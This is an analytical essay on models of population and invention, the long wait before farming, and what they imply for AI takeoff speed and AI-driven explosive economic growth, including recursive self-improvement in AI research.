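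The earlier warm period supports this reply. Farming did not begin anywhere during that period, but it began about ten times during the next warm period. Something about humans or their knowledge had probably changed in between. Accumulated skill is a natural explanation, but a change in the brain or the spread of people to more continents would also fit.

Researchers disagree even about what immediately triggered farming. The Natufians lived in villages in the Near East and gathered wild cereals when the cold suddenly returned, between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago. Richerson and colleagues think the cold set them back, so farming began once the warmth returned. Dow and Reed think drought during this period crowded people into a few well-watered places, where gathering no longer produced enough food and growing crops became worthwhile. Richerson and colleagues object that about 15 similar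 cold spells during the ice age had not led to farming. Radiocarbon dates are especially imprecise for this period, so the order of events is hard to establish.

### Growth that came from new land

Some of the population growth before farming may have needed no new technology. If people cross a land bridge and live there as they did at home, the world's population can grow without any improvement in their methods. Dow and Reed therefore look for rising population density within one region. Birchenall adds that Deevey assumed humans had steadily occupied more land, so the accelerating growth in Deevey's figures comes partly from that assumption.

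The regional areas in Kremer's data allow a rough estimate of how much settling new land contributed to early population growth. Adding the Americas and Australia to the Old World increases the land area by about 55%. If density stayed the same, that would account for about a third of the fourfold population growth between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, measured in doublings. If people at first occupied only 68 million square kilometres of the Old World, the area McEvedy and Jones used for *Homo erectus*, new land would account for almost half. The rest of the estimated growth depends on guesses about density.

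But people couldn't reach all of this land with old techniques. The first Australians had to cross at least 55 miles of open sea. People in Siberia needed tailored clothes and new kinds of shelter. Migration of this kind shows technical progress, even if population density stayed the same everywhere.

A better technique can spread to everyone, but settlers on another continent may lose contact with the people they left. They then add to the world's population without adding much to any one group's supply of inventors. Because Kremer uses a single world total, he counts growth from new land and growth from new ideas as evidence for the same feedback.

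### The same explanation or a different one

The feedback model can easily include climate. In Kremer's production equation, a poor climate works like a reduction in usable land. If land's exponent is one third, halving the usable land halves the population at any given level of technology. With a scale exponent of 1, technology also improves half as fast, and both effects reverse when the climate recovers.

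An ice age would have slowed growth before farming, and growth would have sped up when it ended. That would help explain why the simple hyperbola fits poorly around the beginning of farming. The agreement is only qualitative, because the figures are poor and nobody knows how much ice-age conditions reduced the number of people the land could feed.

*Expanding the causal menu* takes an interventionist approach to changes in human behaviour, in which a factor is a cause if changing it would change the outcome. This test shows where the accounts differ, though the paper doesn't settle this case. In Kremer's model, a larger early population would have shortened the human lag even if the climate had been the same. If farming was impossible in the ice age, as Richerson and colleagues argue, a larger population could have brought it forward only by allowing it to begin in the previous warm period.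 In Dow and Reed's model, a change in climate could end stagnation that would otherwise have lasted indefinitely.

Kremer's explanation essentially holds if shocks only delayed or hurried a population that was already accelerating, but not if progress stopped between shocks, even though larger groups still learn faster. The record doesn't clearly show which happened. The two warm periods suggest that accumulated knowledge mattered, and the many origins of farming suggest that climate did too. The most plausible account is that the feedback between population and invention is one reason progress was slow, but that the human lag may also need a special cause.

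It also makes the outcome less certain. Dow and Reed point out that if the Holocene had been as short as a typical warm period, cold conditions would have begun to return about 5,000 years ago, while farming was still spreading. They think many people might then have gone back to hunting and gathering. In Kremer's simple model, with its fixed supply of land, the population would have kept growing.

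## What the slow start does and does not say about intelligence

The feedback model supports the claim that intelligence brings power only after knowledge accumulates, but not that this accumulation must take a long time. Some people assume both when they cite the human lag as evidence that a very intelligent machine wouldn't transform the world quickly.

### The argument from culture

The argument is usually a reply to an analogy with chimpanzees. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans are vastly more powerful, so perhaps a machine somewhat cleverer than us would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls a related argument "intuitively compelling": human abilities shot up within a few million years of the split from chimpanzees, so AI might also improve very rapidly at some point.

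Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that this analogy misplaces the big change. Humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both developed mostly between the time of early humans and today. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but nobody around them knew any. Vinding adds that going from no science to some science can happen only once. He concludes that one AI system is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world suddenly.

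Pope (2023) makes a similar argument with numbers in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas at once. People who expect it often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope replies that an animal's learning normally dies with it, so better brains "didn't matter much" until culture could preserve what they learned. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, he estimates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He argues that AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so they can't get a comparable jump by starting to preserve it.

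The figures are guesses, and an adjustment in a brain is not a unit of useful knowledge. The figures also make it harder to explain why farming took so long, if culture was that much faster than evolution and had been accumulating since about 600,000 years ago, as the stone tools suggest. The calculation leaves out how many brains there were.

Henrich's work on collective learning supports the argument better, because the gap between Tasmanian and mainland Australian tool kits shows that individual intelligence alone doesn't determine a society's technology.

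Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are so much worse than humans at inventing and teaching because natural selection had not favoured those abilities, not because such abilities appear only in a nearly human brain. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so he expects weaker systems to change the world before much stronger ones arrive. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines this reply critically and finds only slightly more reason to expect a very fast takeoff, calling the arguments on the subject "quite speculative and uncertain."

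None of these writers claims that AI would need thousands of years to matter. Christiano expects growth to speed up greatly before the most capable systems exist. Pope thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. They mainly reject the idea that human evolution shows a small improvement in one mind leading to sudden dominance. Concluding that intelligence is slow to bring power requires treating the length of the human lag as evidence about minds in general.

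### What the growth of the brain shows

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. He sees no sign that better brains became harder and harder to evolve. *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of ours, came about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came about 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Yudkowsky admits that this greatly simplifies the history, since the named fossils are arbitrary markers.

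Yudkowsky's other evidence is that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth that energy, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller and use less. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains, so the extra thinking must have remained worth the energy. Yudkowsky argues that if blind natural selection could improve brains at a steady pace, a machine able to redesign itself should improve much faster. Humans could use the gains from farming and science to support more people, but not to build themselves faster brains.

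This is compatible with the human lag because natural selection favours people who raise more surviving children than their neighbours, whether or not the economy grows. In a Malthusian world, a cleverer family can gradually replace its neighbours while the total population barely changes. The growth of the brain therefore shows that intelligence helped individuals, but not that it soon gave the species much better technology. Slow technological progress also doesn't show that better brains were useless.

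Yudkowsky accepts that brains don't fully explain the Moon landings, because humans are also more numerous than chimpanzees and better at communicating. He takes seriously the possibility that learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, which is close to Vinding's view. But he suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past that threshold, because speech is slow and people can't copy skills directly into each other's heads. He also asks why printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, if the important step was already long past.

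Under the feedback model, printing could have had a larger effect than writing because it connected far more people. In Kremer's table, the world population is about 14 million in 3000 BC, soon after writing began, and about 400 million when printing spread through Europe. So the example of printing doesn't settle whether a large gain from better communication is still to come.

### How the wait depends on numbers and inventiveness

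In Kremer's simple model, the time left until the singularity is

(1−α) / (g · p)

Here 1−α is land's exponent, g is the inventiveness of one person and p is the number of people who share ideas. Doubling either g or p halves the wait between the appearance of intelligence and the start of rapid growth, so the formula doesn't set a fixed number of years for it.

The time left on the curve worked out earlier is 202 billion divided by the population. The table extends this to people more inventive than those on the curve.

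| People sharing ideas | Same inventiveness | 10 times as inventive | 100 times as inventive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 million years | 2 million years | 200,000 years |
| 1 million | 200,000 years | 20,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 million | 2,000 years | 200 years | 20 years |
| 8 billion | 25 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |

The 25 years for today's population illustrates the logic and is not a forecast, since the real trend broke after 1960.

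The table shows why the long wait for a million foragers is a poor guide to how long other minds would need, and why a single brilliant person makes little difference. If one person in every million were a thousand times as inventive as everyone else, the 200,000-year wait would shrink by only about 200 years, which supports Vinding's point about brains in isolation. But if everyone became ten times as inventive, the wait would shrink by 180,000 years.

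Communication affects the wait by changing how many people share ideas. If a million people live in ten equal groups that never meet, each group has a wait of 2 million years. Language, trade and writing can shorten the wait by joining such groups, without any change in the brain.

Population size matters less if the scale exponent is below 1. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, ten times as many people would cut the wait by a factor of only 3.5, while making everyone ten times as inventive would still cut it by a factor of ten. A low exponent therefore strengthens the case that better minds matter more than a larger population.

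Yudkowsky also doubts that adding people helps much. He argues that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew vastly. He mostly blames bureaucracy and the way people organise research, which might not hold back a machine. But he concedes that this is not his field, and the same pattern would appear if ideas had become harder to find.

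Yudkowsky's most vivid example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of internet users who chose their moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, so having more people helped, but not enough to beat one exceptional player. Yudkowsky admits that this evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov could apparently read the team's online discussions.

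### When the wait began

In the argument from the lag, the process starts when modern humans appear with a new kind of mind, which then takes 300,000 years to achieve much. Kremer's data begin 700,000 years earlier, with *Homo erectus*. If his model is right, the feedback was already operating then, and 70% of the time between 1,000,000 BC and the singularity had passed when modern humans appeared.

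The worked curve gives about 200,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, compared with 125,000 in Kremer's table. On this curve, growth had already been slow for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans appeared. It stayed slow for so long afterward because their population was still small, not because a modern brain needs 300,000 years to produce results.

Other starting dates give very different waits. If the important step was cumulative culture, the wait was about 600,000 years, judging by stone tools. If it was language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, the wait was less than a sixth as long as the human lag. Anyone using the lag to predict how long a new kind of intelligence would need first has to decide which of these events its arrival resembles, and the population record doesn't help with that choice.

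The brain also changed during the period Kremer's data cover. Collins notes that braincase volume grew from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over the last million years. Most of that growth came before modern humans appeared. Their braincases later became rounder, and no single date marks the change from ancient to modern brains.

### What a better brain would look like in the data

In Kremer's model, a better brain would raise g. We can check for such a rise by working out the g that each period in his table requires. In the next table, a g of 1 matches the worked curve.

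| Period | Inventiveness the model requires |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 2.0 |
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 0.5 |
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1.5 |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4.9 |
| AD 1–1500 | 0.5 |
| 1500–1960 | 0.9 |

These figures make no sense as a history of mental ability. Early modern humans would have been a quarter as inventive as *Homo erectus*, and the first farmers ten times as inventive as people in the Middle Ages. The calculation attributes to inventiveness everything the simple model omits, including climate, new land, lost skills, institutions and errors in the estimates. The drop from the first period to the second is a factor of 4 using Deevey's guess for the population in 300,000 BC, but it would be 1.4 if the population was half his guess and 15 if it was twice his guess. The figures are therefore compatible with a large improvement in human brains or with none.

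A long wait doesn't rule out a large improvement in intelligence either. If modern humans were twice as inventive as the people they replaced, a population of a million would have faced a wait of 200,000 years instead of 400,000. Someone who looked only at the remaining 200,000 years might conclude that the better brain had made no difference. To measure the effect of the improvement, we'd need to know how long the wait would have been without it.

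Similarly, in Collins's model of evolving inventiveness, the level of inventiveness already reached still matters even when further gains no longer add much to the acceleration, because a population of any given size grows faster when its people are more inventive.

Small mental differences could matter even more if people lose knowledge. In the earlier example with Roodman's constant drain, a population needed more than 1 million people to take off, and one of 1.1 million took about 480,000 years to do so. If those people had been 10% more inventive, they would have taken only about 350,000 years. If they had been 10% less inventive, the threshold would have risen to 1.11 million, so they would never have taken off.

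A modest difference between two species could therefore decide whether their technology ever takes off. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, and suspects that they still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows how accumulating knowledge could require intelligence, even though most visible progress comes from the accumulation.

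### What a newcomer can inherit

Foragers had to wait partly because nobody had yet discovered most of what people know today. A mind that appears now doesn't have to rediscover it. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* distinguishes a person's potential to learn from their peak abilities. Prehistoric and modern people might have similar potential, but modern people are far better at reaching their goals in a world full of tools because they have learned to use those tools.

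If Vinding is right that early humans could have learned modern science, an early human child raised today could learn in about 20 years much of what humanity took 300,000 years to discover. This premise makes individual brains look weak in the past, but it also implies that a newcomer could catch up quickly.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about machines. He accepts that a superintelligence in the thirteenth century, with no other knowledge of physics or chemistry, might take a while to build advanced tools. He finds a similar delay less plausible today, when laboratories can make proteins to order and scientists have collected vast amounts of data.

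How fast the newcomers multiply also matters. Suppose 1,000 people have techniques that can feed only 1,000. On the worked curve, they would take about 200 million years to reach 8 billion. Now suppose they inherit techniques and land that could feed 8 billion. Their growth would then be limited by how fast they reproduce, rather than by how fast they invent. At 2.1% a year, the fastest world population has ever grown, they would reach 8 billion in about 760 years. If they could double every year, it would take about 23 years.

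No human population can double every year, but people can copy an AI program as quickly as they can provide computers to run it. If AI programs can multiply quickly and use what people already know, the model that explains humanity's slow start gives no reason to expect AI to have one too.

The example exaggerates how easy it is to inherit knowledge. A thousand people couldn't run all the farms and factories that support 8 billion, and in Henrich's model a group that small would lose some of its harder skills. An AI system working alongside existing people and factories wouldn't face that problem to the same degree, but it might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Yudkowsky himself suggests that skill at doing good science may pass mainly through a few traditions of experts, who can't fully explain what they do.

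Some research also depends on slow or expensive equipment. Faster thinking wouldn't give astronomers more telescopes or physicists more particle accelerators. Mathematics, by contrast, is limited almost entirely by thought. Yudkowsky points out that many laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, rather than instruments, often limit the work. How quickly a newcomer could improve on existing technology would depend on how common such laboratories are and how long experiments and construction take today. We can learn almost nothing about either from the length of the forager era.

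## Whether AI would restart the acceleration

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated as long as extra output supported more people, who were all potential inventors. This feedback ended when richer parents began to have smaller families, so rising output no longer led to more potential inventors. Much of the output went into machines instead, such as power looms, which could each replace dozens of weavers but could not invent a better loom.

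On one popular account, AI would restore the link between output and new ideas. If a computer program can do research, anyone with money can get more researchers by buying more computers. Extra output would again lead to extra ideas, as it did when more food meant more people, and growth would accelerate again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give this as the first of three reasons why AI might bring explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous record.

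On this account, an AI no cleverer than a human researcher would be enough to restore the feedback loop between ideas and growth if copies were cheap. Higher output would pay for more copies, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### What the research equation requires

Kremer's general research equation still applies, with research effort, R, in place of the number of people:

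dA/dt = g · R^ψ · A^φ

Here A is technology, and φ measures the returns to existing ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g · R^ψ · A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the last factor shrinks as technology improves, so a fixed amount of research produces slower and slower growth.

The best-known estimate of φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. Roodman notes that their data for the United States between 1930 and 2015 imply a φ of about −2.1 if ψ is 1. Each doubling of technology then cuts the growth that a given research team can produce to less than an eighth. Growth can continue only if research effort keeps growing too. In the long run, technology grows ψ/(1−φ), or about 0.32, times as fast as research effort, so keeping technology growing by 1% a year takes about 3% more research effort every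 year.

Now suppose research effort rises in proportion to technology, as it might if better software let a fixed stock of computers run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(ψ+φ−1), so growth accelerates only if ψ/(1−φ) is above 1. With Bloom's estimate, a 10% improvement in technology adds 10% to research effort, which in the long run supports only about a 3% improvement in technology, so the feedback dies out.

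The answer changes if output can also buy machines that do all the other work. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A · K^β

where K is everything that investment can add to, such as factories, robots and AI workers. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. If 1% more output pays for 1% more research and 1% more K, the research eventually adds 0.32% to output and the extra K adds β%. Each round of growth is bigger than the last if

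ψ/(1−φ) + β > 1

When people do most of the work, β is roughly capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put that share at 42% for the United States in 2023. If AI could do every job, doubling all the machines might double output, which would make β equal to 1. The table gives the sum for Bloom's estimate and for a φ of −3.0. Roodman gets the second figure from the same data by treating research as something bought with output, without adjusting for rising wages.

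| What investment can add to | β | Sum if φ = −2.1 | Sum if φ = −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, with people doing the rest | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Everything but land, if land's exponent is one third | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Everything but natural resources, if their exponent is 10% | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.25 |

So growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because extra machines more than make up for the harder search. In Roodman's example, which uses a resource exponent of 10%, the economy tends to explode or collapse instead of settling down unless φ is below −9, and neither estimate is close to that.

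This is the same condition that makes growth hyperbolic in Kremer's model, with machines taking the place of people. Kremer's foragers and farmers could increase every input except land, which puts them in the second row. With Bloom's value of φ, their growth would not have accelerated. The case that AI would accelerate growth is stronger, because a modern economy probably depends less on land and because a firm can build computers faster than a family can raise children.

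### How fast a machine workforce could grow

A sum above 1 means that growth would accelerate, but not necessarily that it would soon reach 30% a year. To work out what 30% growth would require, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology stands still and that investment goes into ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save.

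They estimate the cost from the price of computer chips and a guess that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. That gives $15,000 per worker, so a savings rate of 20%, about what Western countries have often saved, would be enough for explosive growth. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in less than a decade. But the estimate leaves out robots and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

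An earlier report by Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), compared many growth models and reached a similar view. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

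### Tasks that hold back the rest

The calculations so far assume that AI can do nearly every job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that the tasks machines can't do may limit the whole economy, however productive machines become. Their model still allows explosive growth if AI takes over both production and research completely.

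If an AI system could design a house in a second for free, a town would still get no more houses than its bricklayers and electricians could build. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like bricklaying and wiring weak links. How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes nearly every task hard to do without.

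Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, in unlimited amounts and at no cost, US output would rise by only about 18%. They take such work to be a third of the economy. Unlimited software, which makes up about 2% of the economy, would add less than 1%.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a far bigger effect from a similar model. If machines take over 90% of tasks, output rises a hundredfold, compared with 2.7-fold by Jones and Tonetti's method. Erdil and Besiroglu set σ at 0.5 in this example, which alone would raise the 2.7-fold gain to tenfold. The other factor of ten arises because they move all the people and equipment that machines replace to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti leave the output of those tasks unchanged.

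This matters for cognitive work too. If everyone AI replaced could do the remaining jobs equally well and had enough equipment, the gain would be nearly 80% instead of 18%. Retraining accountants as electricians takes time, so the gain would probably be closer to 18% at first and closer to 80% later.

A hundredfold rise would mean explosive growth if it took less than about 17 years, even if growth then returned to normal. But such a rise requires an enormous number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to transform a workforce of billions.

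### When machines take over more tasks each year

Jones and Tonetti's main model covers the long run, when machines will take over more tasks. They first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Across US private business, machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving work to machines that then kept improving.

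In the model, automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and the new ideas make more tasks worth automating. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, close to Bloom's estimate, and run the model with machines improving at two different speeds.

| | Machines improve as in US business overall | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
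| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Outcome | income 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Even in the second scenario, weak links delay the explosion. An ordinary hyperbola with the same starting growth and feedback would reach infinity in about 23 years, while the full model takes almost 40. The second scenario also starts at about twice the usual growth rate, so it is better read as an upper extreme than a forecast. Jones and Tonetti expect an outcome between the two scenarios.

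The result depends on whether people remain essential to any task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower scenario, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which one we were in. The same is true in Roodman's simulated economies.

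The historical estimates are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement." If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The paper is a preliminary draft, too. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites a version in which growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Its author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come much sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

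*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the disagreement to weak links. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Computers can already invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert. Jones adds that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s without making us 100 million times as productive.

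The comparison is fair for computers that carry out instructions, but less convincing for AI that can also choose the matrix, because choosing would no longer be a weak link. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but they prevent an explosion only if machines can never do some of the essential work.

### Physical limits, regulation and steady growth

Limits on energy, materials and room would eventually stop any economy from growing by 30% a year, but they don't rule out a short period of very fast growth. If the world could support an economy ten times as large as today's, output could grow by 30% a year for nearly nine years before it reached the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow.

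Scarce resources could also slow growth long before any absolute limit. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the sum stays above 1 as long as resources that investment can't increase have an exponent below 0.32. The equation holds this exponent constant. But if other inputs can't easily replace energy or land, its share of costs will rise as everything else gets cheaper, and the exponent could reach 0.32 after growth has already sped up.

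Governments might also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI would gain so much from it. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and Britain had given up the bans by the 1840s. This is a good precedent for how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but a weaker one for large data centres, because they can't be smuggled.

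Economic growth in the richest countries has also been steady. Jones notes that the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electricity and computers. If those inventions didn't speed up growth, AI might not either.

According to the broken-link account, electric motors and ordinary computers made people more productive but didn't turn output into new researchers, so there was no reason for growth to keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu add that if growth depends on the number of researchers, it can't be much faster than population growth in the long run. That would explain why no leading economy has grown faster than about 3% a year for long.

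But as Roodman points out, US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. The theory can explain this only if something else, such as a rising share of people doing research, happened to make up for the fall. Because steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, Roodman can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer pattern. Even so, 150 years of steady growth is far better documented than anything in the Malthusian era, so it should make us cautious about predicting a sudden change.

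### Does AI research already feed itself?

The feedback might begin within AI research, long before machines can do most other work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems help researchers find still better algorithms.

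The technology here is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- **How well research effort pays off.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, including the computing power spent on experiments. This makes the return, ψ/(1−φ), about 1.
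- **How much better algorithms improve AI.** Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI, so one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms.
- **How much better AI adds to research effort.** Almost nobody has measured this directly.

A one-point improvement therefore sustains the loop if it adds at least 15% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a more recent Claude model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach 15% a point.

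The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from staff judging their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The return on research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The lowest is for small systems, and the highest includes improvements beyond the first stage of training. The table compares the threefold rate they use with the tenfold one. A value above 1 in the table means the loop sustains itself. A rate below threefold would make the loop weaker still.

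| Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

So the finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining holds for most of these figures, but not for the most favourable pair. Even that pair overstates how much AI speeds up its own development, because making researchers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

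Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, though much of their evidence comes from the companies that sell the technology. Anthropic says its engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools rose a hundredfold in six months. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a hundredfold rise could have started from almost nothing. The figures show that developers rely on AI far more than they did, but not how much faster it helps them find better algorithms.

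Rapid progress alone wouldn't prove that the loop had closed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI can advance quickly without self-amplification, for instance because its developers are very productive. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and rising difficulty can end it. In a version of the paper's model with several developers, sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single developer is.

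### From better AI to a bigger economy

A return of about 1 for AI algorithms is three times Bloom's estimate for the US economy. This might support Karnofsky's view, in *A note on historical economic growth*, that automating research would be enough for explosive growth even if people still produced most goods. With Bloom's estimate, automating research wouldn't be enough, because the sum in the first row of the earlier table is well below 1. If AI software is much easier to improve than other technology, research on AI could accelerate first and then speed up research on everything else.

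But improvement in AI software might stop before it affected much else. If an algorithm already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can make it only twice as fast. Some better algorithms work only with more computing power. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability stops rising once the available computers cannot support better algorithms. A burst of AI progress could therefore pause until developers built more data centres, which takes money, electricity and local consent. In the first three months of 2026, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects because of local opposition.

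AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct more quickly and easily than it can check a business plan or nursing care. Total output could then keep growing at nearly its usual rate despite rapid progress in mathematics and software, because other tasks would still limit growth.

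So far, figures for the whole economy show little sign of AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Neither figure rules out a later explosion in growth, since in Jones and Tonetti's model growth stays close to normal for decades while machines take over one task after another. But the claim that AI will repair the link from output to new ideas remains a prediction, because the original loop needed output to produce additional researchers, and so far money has bought AI systems that help existing ones.

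### How much depends on the historical curve

Karnofsky concludes that his case for AI-driven growth would be "some amount weaker" but would mostly survive if better data showed that growth hadn't accelerated steadily in the past. Its main support comes from growth models in which machines can do both research and other work, and those models predict explosive growth regardless of how ancient economies grew. He adds that Hanson's separate growth modes also point to a dramatic speed-up, perhaps within a century. He argues that either reading of history is enough to reject the view that growth has always been constant and that any forecast of a break therefore needs extraordinary evidence.

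Garfinkel draws a less favourable conclusion from the same doubts. If growth did not accelerate continuously, people lose one of their main reasons for expecting an explosion. A one-off industrial transition shows that growth can change speed, but not that it tends to keep doing so. Hanson's pattern can't fully replace the curve as evidence, because it relies on only two or three changes of growth mode.

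The AI calculations support Karnofsky in one respect, because they don't use numbers from the historical curve. They use a modern estimate of φ and assume land matters less than it once did. The modern estimate fits the historical curve badly. If ψ is 1 and land's exponent is one third, Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55 requires a φ of about −0.35, far above Bloom's −2.1. Either ideas now get harder to find much faster than they used to, or the simple feedback doesn't explain the past acceleration. In either case, growth can still explode in the AI models.

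The curve also provides the only real test of the closed loop, because the Malthusian era is the only long period in which extra output regularly led to more inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu list the acceleration in that era as one of three successful predictions of the growth theory they use, although they would still find their argument persuasive if the theory explained history badly. The other two predictions are that growth would stop accelerating when population growth slowed, and that leading economies would never grow much faster than their populations for long. Both concern the modern period, when the loop was already broken.
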